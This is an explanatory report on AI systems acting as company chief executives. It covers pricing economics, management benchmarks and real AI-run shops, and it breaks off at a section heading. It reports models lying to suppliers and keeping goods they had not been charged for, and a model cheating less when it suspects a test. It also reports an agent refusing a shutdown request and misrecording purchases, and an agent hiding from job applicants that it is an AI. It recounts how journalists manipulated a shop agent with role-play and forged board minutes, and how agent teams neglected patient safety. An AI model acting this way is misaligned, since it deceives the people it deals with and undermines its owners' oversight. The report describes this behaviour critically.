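# AI systems as chief executives, and how the firms they run would compete

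## What it means for an AI system to run a company

An AI-run firm is a company in which an AI system, called the firm's AI chief executive, makes the executive decisions about pricing, spending, investment and strategy. People may still own the firm or work in it. A few small businesses already operate this way, and some technology executives expect large ones to follow. If they do, AI-run firms will compete with one another and with companies that people manage. How that competition would go is an open question. Prices might settle at a level that suits customers and still keeps the firms in business, the firms might keep prices high together, or one of them might take over the market.

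"AI company" can mean a company that an AI system runs, such as a shop where a model chooses the stock and the prices. More often it means a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which is more clearly called an "AI developer". This report covers both, partly because an AI developer could become both by handing its management to a model it had trained.

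### Four degrees of delegation

Companies can give AI a lot of work without giving it any power to decide. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studies what people want from AI agents, which are models that use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. It separates execution, or how much of a task the AI performs, from leadership, or how much the AI directs the activity. Participants often wanted an agent to do most of the work while a person kept the consequential choices. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with tasks. A company could therefore use AI to write all its code and invoices and still be run entirely by people. A useful test of whether AI runs a company is which decisions take effect without a person's approval.

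At the lowest degree, AI advises a human chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is building an agent to help with his job, but he still makes the decisions. According to The Next Web's *Meta's CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, the unfinished tool already fetched information faster than Meta's ordinary reporting lines.

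A company goes further when it lets software run one function. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, describes how ride-hailing platforms use algorithms to hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss drivers, and to set fares by what each rider seems willing to pay. Two drivers waiting side by side at an airport may get different offers for the same trip. The software has real authority, since no manager approves each fare, but only over managing drivers and setting fares. People still decide which cities to enter and how much to invest.

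At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent has executive authority under a human owner. The start-up Andon Labs put the agent, named Luna, in charge of hiring, inventory, pricing and dealings with suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). But people signed the lease and set a budget of $100,000, and Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, Moneywise reported. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the two shop workers Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs. Skyfall AI, which bought three businesses for its own AI chief executive to run, also leaves goals and larger decisions to a human owner.

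An AI-only firm goes further and has no human employees or managers. One attempt, a software company of eleven agents, began in February 2026 with one human board member, who set the direction and did none of the work. *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* reports that by day 30 the company had spent $4,999 on computing and earned $207. The agents built products quickly but struggled to find buyers. The trade publication Reworked reported a far better result for Felix Craft, an agent that started with $1,000 and took in more than $62,000 in three weeks. Such ventures may still need a person at the start. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a human handled the banking steps that an AI system cannot legally take.

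An executive title is weak evidence that an AI system runs a company. In September 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Hong Kong-listed games company, appointed an AI-powered virtual character named Tang Yu as its "rotating CEO". Cheng (2022) reported in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise* that the AI team to which Tang Yu belonged sent out nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings and managed 90 percent of leave reviews. Yu Le, who headed the company's digital human programme, said that Tang Yu would need to accumulate data for a long time before it could learn and decide independently. NetDragon had automated some paperwork and presented the system as a character. NetDragon (2024) later announced that Tang Yu had won an industry prize for China's best virtual employee.

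*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) offers a reason why companies have been slow to go further. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every circumstance. When a decision can be reduced to a calculation, a manager adds less, and a machine can take over. But the paper argues that because circumstances change unpredictably, no corporation yet does without managerial discretion. This argument is strongest against fixed programs. A language model can at least respond to a situation for which it has no rule, so whether it could exercise that discretion depends on how good its judgment is, which is an empirical question.

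### Where the scenario comes from

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did much to popularise the idea of a large company under an AI chief executive. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler), Altman said it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen supposed that he meant parts of the company, Altman replied that he meant the whole thing. He described the idea as a planning exercise that involves imagining an AI system that runs OpenAI much better than he does, asking what stands in its way, and organising the company accordingly. He thought that AI could be running most of a significant division within "some small single-digit number of years".

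Cowen objected that the public side of a chief executive's job is becoming more important. Altman answered that he could keep the public role while the AI system decided what to do. That would be the reverse of Tang Yu's case, because a human would present decisions that a machine had made. Outsiders might find it hard to tell such a firm from an ordinary one.

Altman returned to the theme in February 2026, when he told Forbes that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system, as Agarwal (2026) reported. In New Delhi that month he said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", according to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*. By about July he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman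 wanted an AI CEO* quotes him as saying that people want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and "don't really want an AI CEO". He added that AI systems still struggle with a kind of judgment that people are very good at. Better models might acquire that judgment, but people might still want to know who is responsible. Because Altman sells AI, his remarks are better evidence of what an AI developer has considered doing than of what AI can do.

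The other main source is a 2025 scenario from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It describes a firm with no human employees, made up of specialised agents under a central agent, with an AI chief executive that sets strategy. BCG asks an insurance executive to imagine waking up to news of such a rival, which offers premiums 50% lower and settles claims in minutes. BCG did not know whether AI-only firms were five years away or fifteen, and it expected human founders to define the mission and carry the legal duties. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, gave incumbents much the same warning at a Fortune conference in June 2026, as Lichtenberg reported. He guessed that AI could replace the people who run a vending machine business now, those at a company like Walmart in perhaps two years, and those in health care in perhaps five.

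The insurer is an illustration, and it could not halve its premiums just by having no staff. If an insurer pays out $60 in claims for every $100 it collects, it would also have to cut claims to charge $50. The scenario also assumes that a single AI-only insurer competes with companies run by people. That insurer only has to charge somewhat less than they do, and can keep the rest of its cost advantage as profit. Once a second AI-only insurer enters with the same low costs, the price depends on how the two behave towards each other.

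### Costs, prices and market shares

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer, while fixed costs are those a firm pays however many customers it has. BCG expects AI-only firms to spend on computing, infrastructure and energy instead of wages and offices. In 2025, it estimated that the cost of using AI models was falling about tenfold a year.

Suppose that two AI-run firms sell similar bookkeeping apps, and that one more customer costs either firm $2 a month. To find how many thousand customers a firm has, start from 14, subtract twice its own price in dollars and add its rival's price. A firm that raises its price by $1 then loses 2,000 customers, of whom half go to the rival and half do without. Before fixed costs, the monthly results are these:

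| Prices | Customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge $6 | 8,000 each | $32,000 each |
| Both firms charge $8 | 6,000 each | $36,000 each |
| One charges $6.50, the other $8 | 9,000 and 4,500 | $40,500 and $27,000 |

The competitive price here is $6. If the rival stays at $6, a firm that moves to $5 or $7 earns $30,000 instead of $32,000, so neither firm gains by changing its price alone. Economists call this a one-shot Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both apps would choose, is $8.

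Both firms are better off at $8 than at $6, but each is tempted to drop to $6.50 while the other stays at $8. If they still keep prices above $6, that is tacit collusion when they do it without communication or agreement, and they have formed a cartel when they agree to it.

The competitive price depends heavily on how alike the products are. If the two apps were identical, either firm could win every customer by charging a cent less, and the firms would undercut each other until the price was near the marginal cost of $2. In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen described a similar case to Altman, in which a traveller might find a hotel with OpenAI's best model and then book it through a cheaper agent, so OpenAI could charge no more commission than the cheapest service. Altman agreed that margins would fall dramatically on most goods and services. Cowen then asked how such commissions would pay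 for a smarter model. The same problem arises in any market with fixed costs, because a price equal to a constant marginal cost leaves nothing to cover them.

Market share is a firm's portion of total sales, and concentration is how much of those sales go to a few firms. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. Two equal firms give 50² + 50² = 5,000, ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index depends on the relative sizes of firms as well as their number, so a market with one firm at 70% and three at 10% scores 5,200, higher than a market with two equal firms.

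A cost advantage need not produce much market concentration. If one of the bookkeeping firms cuts its marginal cost from $2 to 50 cents, the new competitive prices are $5.20 for that firm and $5.80 for its rival. The cheaper firm's share rises from 50% to only about 55%, because many customers prefer the other app. If the apps were identical, it could charge just under $2 and take the whole market. Whether the insurer in BCG's scenario would drive out its rivals therefore depends on how readily customers would substitute one policy for another.

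The HHI does not measure whether firms collude or who makes their decisions, and both matter for AI-run firms. It is 5,000 whether both bookkeeping firms charge $6 or both charge $8. Ten equal firms score 1,000 even if the same AI model sets the price in every one.

### Three senses of "stable" competition

Stable competition between AI-run firms can mean three things. It can mean that prices neither collapse towards or below marginal cost nor get stuck near the monopoly price. It can also mean that firms cover their costs and stay in business, or that no firm grows until it has the market to itself.

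A market can pass one of these tests and fail another. If each bookkeeping firm has fixed costs of $30,000 a month, both make $2,000 a month at the competitive price of $6 and stay in business. Under a durable cartel at $8, both firms remain solvent with half the market each, and only the customers are worse off, because they pay a third more. In a price war at $4, each firm serves 10,000 customers and loses $10,000 a month. Customers benefit until one firm runs out of money and the survivor can raise its price. A failure of prices has then led to a failure of survival and then to a takeover.

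Firms can also fail without harming competition. If AI-run firms are cheap to start, half the firms in a market might fail and be replaced every year while prices stay close to the competitive level. An experiment in which every simulated firm survives therefore doesn't show whether customers paid $6 or $8. Falling prices are ambiguous too, because a firm that keeps cutting its costs and passing on the savings may eventually take the whole market.

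## How an AI chief executive makes decisions, and how well

In the bookkeeping example, each firm could work out exactly how many customers it would lose by raising its price by $1. Real chief executives have to guess, and may not learn for months whether they guessed right. Researchers have built several simulations that put language models in this position. The best models analyse a simulated business with some skill, but most run it badly. In the most detailed simulation, a fixed program that followed simple rules made more money than any of the models.

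### One decision cycle

That simulation comes from *CEO-BENCH*, a paper by Princeton researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026). It puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent runs it for 500 simulated days, one week at a time. The agent writes short programs that call 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. Its score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops early if cash falls below zero.

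The agent starts each week with the company's records, a searchable database of 19 tables that hold orders, subscriptions, support tickets and every movement of cash. It can also read a simulated social media feed, where customers complain and competitors announce improvements. It can learn from these sources which customers cancelled, but it has to infer their reasons.

Most of what matters for setting a price is hidden from the agent. NovaMind's potential customers fall into 26 groups, and each customer has a maximum price and a standard of quality that rises with the price. Someone who would pay at most $50 a month might accept a mediocre product at $20 but expect a very good one at $45. Customers subscribe only if the price is within their maximum and the product meets their standard at that price. If several plans qualify, they choose the one that exceeds their standard by the most.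 If none qualifies when the next bill is due, they cancel. Preferences drift over time, and the agent can't see some groups until it pays for market research.

An agent can still infer a good deal from which customers pay and which leave. On day 231 of one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped customers by plan and join date, then counted how many had renewed. On one plan, 20 of about 680 early customers had cancelled, compared with all of the about 10,600 later customers on another plan. The program applied these rates to the bills due in the following week and predicted about $142,000 in renewals.

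The agent also has to estimate what its competitor will do. The competitor in CEO-Bench has no prices and acts only by raising the quality that customers expect. Some of these increases follow a fixed schedule. Others respond to the agent, and equal 20% to 50% of the agent's total quality improvement so far. The agent never sees the schedule and has to detect the competitor's moves from announcements and cancellations.

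The AI chief executive then forecasts the company's cash. Each day, NovaMind's cash rises by its subscription payments and its income from advertisements inside the product. It falls by the company's spending on computing capacity, customers' usage, operations and support, product development, research projects, market research and its own advertising. The company pays most costs immediately, but the revenue they produce can arrive weeks later, so a company that is gaining customers quickly can still run out of money. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 estimated that cash would rise by about $24,000 in the next week if 90% of customers with bills due renewed, and fall by about $53,000 if only 65% did.

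After making a forecast, the agent sets prices and budgets, which affect one another. The simulator calculates the expected number of new prospects in a customer group by adding the effects of advertising and word of mouth, then multiplying the sum by the company's reputation in that group and by other factors, such as the season and how much of the market is left. If reputation halves, every advertising dollar brings in half as many prospects. Successful advertising can damage reputation, because new customers may overload the company's computers and make the service worse for everyone.

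The agent then writes notes for later weeks. At the start of each simulated week, Chen and colleagues' harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, clears the history of actions and keeps only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agent edits. The agent therefore loses any strategy it doesn't write down, and a mistaken belief in the file can affect its decisions for months. The stronger models often recorded what they would do if renewals fell or a competitor acted.

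Finally, the agent advances the clock and waits. The length and benefit of a research project are uncertain. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a similar simulation, stock arrives after five to ten days and new capacity after three to seven weeks. By the time a result appears, the agent has usually made several more decisions, so it has to judge which decision caused the result.

### Sixteen models against a fixed rule

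Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models ended any run with more than the $1 million they started with, and four went bankrupt every time. The table shows some of the results.

| Chief executive | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
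| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

The models' best runs make them look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its average across the three was about $3.8 million if a bankrupt company is worth nothing. An investor with a hundred start-ups might accept those odds, but the owner of a single company might not. Qwen 3.7 Max survived every run but lost almost two-thirds of its money even in its best one.

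Refusals also complicate Fable 5's score. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's project page *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that, in the first release of the results, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two, Opus 4.8 handled some requests that Fable 5 had refused. The same page listed GPT-5.5 among the models that finished above $1 million. In the later table, GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through one run but ended its best run with $33,000. With three runs per model, a little luck can move a model far up or down the ranking.

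The successful models followed different strategies. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and built a large customer base, then became passive once it had a cash reserve, and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and was still revising its plans late in the run. Opus 4.7, which did much worse, turned early to cutting costs and protecting its cash.

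Because this scoring system counts only cash, losing every customer by day 420 is not a mistake. Near the end, the chief executive scores higher if it stops investing and collects whatever subscriptions remain. The owner of a real company could sell a loyal customer base or keep earning from it, and so would want the chief executive to preserve it. How an AI chief executive treats its customers may depend heavily on whether its owner rewards it for cash this year or for the value of the company.

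The stronger models also targeted their spending more precisely. Fable 5 put 88% of its development budget into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Competitors in the simulation copy such improvements more slowly than general ones. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their own cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the models that always went bankrupt.

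The rule-based baseline beat every model while doing very little. It fixes prices, usage limits and the product's quality tier, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. Part of its advantage is that Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rule in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each model had to discover which prices and customers were profitable while spending its own money. A company entering a new market could not run such a search first. The rule's steadiness probably also helped, because an agent that reacts to every bad week pays for each change of course, and a passive one loses customers it could have kept.

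Even so, a rule simple enough to write down made a profit, and no model found a policy as good. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could earn at most roughly $2.2 billion in the simulation, more than a hundred times what the rule earned.

The task became significantly easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harness also affected performance. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own minimal harness, as did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Chen and colleagues suspect that the built-in instructions in these coding tools suit software engineering better than management. The agents also took far fewer steps per simulated day in both tools. Two firms that use the same model in different harnesses could therefore have AI chief executives of very different quality.

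OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, and the fixed rule's lead may already be gone. In CEO Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 Max and the newer GPT-6 Astra all beat a fixed rule that its designers had also chosen by a search.

### One vending machine for a year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a more current comparison, using a smaller business. A model starts with $500 and runs one simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. It pays a daily fee of $2, and the run ends if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones may go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model has to stay coherent for far longer than in an ordinary conversation.

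In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench ranking with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Newer models did not always do better. Opus 5.5 finished with $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 finished with $5,422.

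Computing fees were small next to these balances, but they varied widely. A simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% as much. For a business this small, the cheaper model makes almost as much profit after fees, about $14,300 compared with $14,700.

The leading models still make far less than Andon Labs thinks is possible. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure from the simulation's conditions, so the comparison is less direct than one with the score of a person who had played the game. By September, the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though AI progress has seldom kept a steady pace for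 that long.

Some of the profits came from lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were the real prices. In another, it claimed to have paid $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for. But Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, never lied, so a model can succeed in this business without deceit.

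Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged, and doubted that its trading partners were real. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions had some basis, since the benchmark's public description warns of dishonest and failing suppliers. Fable 5.2 might be bolder in a real business, so its low rank could understate its ability.

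A model that recognises a test could also look more honest than it is. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, an owner could not assume that a model would behave as well in a real company as it did in a simulated one.

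### Raising money before it runs out

NovaMind and the vending business can spend only their starting cash and what they earn. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes financing the main problem instead. An agent acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers, and has to keep the company solvent for 132 months, through good years and a recession.

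Each month the agent can close the books, ask for outside money, or do nothing. Closing the books gives it accurate accounts, but uses up a month in which it could have raised funds. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. Borrowing is easier than selling shares, but the company has to pay interest and eventually repay the loan. Selling shares adds no regular payments, but each successful round makes the next one harder. Because the chance of success depends on the economy as well as on the company, the best time to raise money is often before the company needs it.

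Only 16% of runs by the 11 models lasted the full 132 months, and most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. GPT-5.4 studied the company at the start and then did nothing in 99% of months until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made repeated forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until it had almost none left. Two human finance professionals lasted the full period, closing the books in 94% of months and building up a large reserve before the downturn.

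The size of this gap is uncertain. The two professionals may have been the same people who checked the simulator's accounts, and so already have known the simulator, since both pairs had more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience. Each model's result averages about five runs, and the best performer was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that survived in 80% of its runs and easily beat a version more than forty times its size. The models also date from early 2026 or before. The two failures are still informative because neither came from an inability to analyse a company. GPT-5.4 stopped retrieving new information, and Qwen3.5-397B kept retrieving it but didn't act on it.

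### When many agents share the work

A single agent makes all the decisions in each of these businesses. A larger AI-run firm would probably divide decisions among several agents, as in BCG's scenario of specialised agents under a central one. Even if every agent is a copy of the same model, each one has different information. In the system that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues built for *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), every agent has its own role, tools and conversation. Its only information about what the others are doing comes from messages and shared files.

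Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. In one task, they asked for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

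No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445, even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour the patients over the budget.

Teams gave the patients less weight than single agents did. When a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, wrote the program, the share of sepsis cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent wrote it. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. An owner who tests a single copy of a model therefore cannot predict how safely a company of copies would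 act.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents do less about a problem when they are part of a group. Coders in a team were less likely to test the finished program, so they often didn't discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. An owner usually wants an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here each coder was assigned one part of the program and nobody was in charge of the whole.

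Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. On the sepsis task, the gap remained when coders reviewed one another's work, when reviewers looked specifically for safety problems, and when every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what safety required, then name one coder as safety lead with the power to change any part of the program.

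Requiring the coders to report safety concerns to the manager also failed to close the gap. AI-run firms could have a similar problem, because an AI chief executive to whom every other agent reports can act only on problems that those agents find and pass on. A separate agent with the time and authority to check the whole business may be safer, although Srinivasan and colleagues tested software and consulting tasks, not the running of a company.

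In the sepsis task, safety also raised treatment costs, because a program that catches more cases has to treat more patients. If two AI-run firms sold such programs, the one without a safety lead could attract hospitals with lower treatment costs, at least until they noticed the missed cases.

### What the simulations leave out

Chen and colleagues left fundraising, legal compliance and security out of CEO-Bench to keep its cost down. They also reduced the product to a single measure of quality, because they found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing it. An agent can improve NovaMind's software but cannot invent a different product. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about whether an AI chief executive could find a new line of business when the old one declines.

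None of these simulated companies has employees with interests of their own. NovaMind's customer support is a budget item, and the lender's finance staff produce whatever report the agent requests. A real chief executive has to recruit people, settle disputes and notice when a manager is hiding bad news. The lender's simulation includes fundraising, but a formula determines whether investors agree, so the agent never has to persuade anyone or answer questions about its plans.

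Legal and social consequences are also weaker in the simulation than in real life. The vending score counts only the final bank balance, so a false quote that lowers a supplier's price raises the score. A real supplier that discovered the lie might refuse to deal with the firm again, warn others or go to court. Chen and colleagues also point out that the suppliers in Vending-Bench are played by language models, which may reward promises that a real supplier would not believe. Real customers can be harder to handle than simulated ones. Anthropic reported that its employees goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

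The simulations are harder than real life in some ways because of what they leave out. A real AI chief executive could consult its owner, hire a lawyer or take over a company that already had customers and years of records. Most of these tests allow no outside help, and NovaMind starts with no customers.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models start businesses with real money instead of using a simulator. In results from December 2026, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Three days is too short to tell whether a business will succeed, but it is long enough to find that a real advertisement may attract nobody. NovaMind never has this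 problem because CEO-Bench uses a formula to turn advertising into prospective customers.

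## What happened when AI systems ran real businesses

Several companies have left AI systems in charge of real shops and software businesses for weeks or months. Most of these businesses lost money or have yet to report a profit. The clearest account of fast growth comes from a company that built the AI system and owns the business.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the workplace chat service Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also acted as its wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

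The shop ran for about a month and lost money. The steepest drop in its value came from tungsten cubes, which employees goaded Claudius into selling at a loss. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. Customers also talked it into giving discounts and free goods. One customer questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

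Claudius also lost money when nobody was pressuring it. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On the morning of 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic never found out why.

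Anthropic then gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and installed machines in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, says Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. People still approved its purchases, delivered the goods and rescued it from bad deals. Over several months, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

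The second phase also had an AI chief executive, named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets for Claudius and decided whether it could be lenient with customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount would have cost only part of it. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

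Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. An agent that designed custom merchandise was more successful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. One of the most effective changes was a simple requirement that Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

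Neither agent noticed that one proposed deal was illegal. An engineer suggested agreeing in advance on a January price for onions, and Seymour Cash offered a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. Another employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. It was also a bad deal because the shop was taking on a risk without charging for it. If the price had doubled, the shop would have owed $260.

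### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees knew the shop was their own company's experiment, so in November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine at the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, a Journal columnist, described the result in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius ordered the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Stern received the deliveries, filled the machine and recorded its contents. Customers paid on the honour system.

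The business lasted three weeks, and Stern called it bankrupt. At one point it was more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal later returned a PlayStation 5 that Claudius had bought for "marketing purposes", which would have reduced the loss.

Nearly 70 journalists could send messages to Claudius, and some of them tried to break it. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

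After a week, Anthropic switched to a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. For a while the agents refused to lower prices. Then Long produced forged board minutes suspending Seymour Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news on, Seymour Cash accepted it, and everything was free again. The second agent added little protection because it could not check who was on the board any better than the first. A single verified channel for the owner's instructions might have helped more.

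Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its instructions because the conversation had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The version in the newsroom also had fewer safeguards than the Claude models Anthropic sells.

Vendo, a later Andon Labs agent, was harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked it to buy supplies for the event and tried to trick it. Lichtenberg reported that it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and rushed to order everything the night before. It also refused a Fortune employee's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Customers should not be able to switch off a shop's manager, but the owner needs a way to do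 so.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

An AI agent named Luna took on a much larger job at Andon Market, a shop that opened in April 2026. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. Luna hired staff, chose stock, set prices, designed the brand and decided the opening hours, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, and the staff greet customers and restock the shelves.

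After 13 days, Luna wrote in the Andon Labs post *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing. It had arranged to sell some goods on consignment, so the shop would pay for them only once they sold. Luna expected to make a profit within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Months later, The Next Web reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. At $7,500 a month, rent alone would use up its $100,000 budget in just over 13 months.

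Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes making an offer after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes did not say it was an AI system unless an applicant asked, because it expected disclosure to "deter good applicants". In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*, an employee said that working for Luna was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

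The Next Web reports that Luna was lax with a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

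Many of Luna's other mistakes were clerical. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Two doctors tried to buy mugs in June but could not pay for them in the shop. Customers normally pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. In an ordinary shop, an assistant can still take payment when the manager is away.

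### Mona's café in Stockholm

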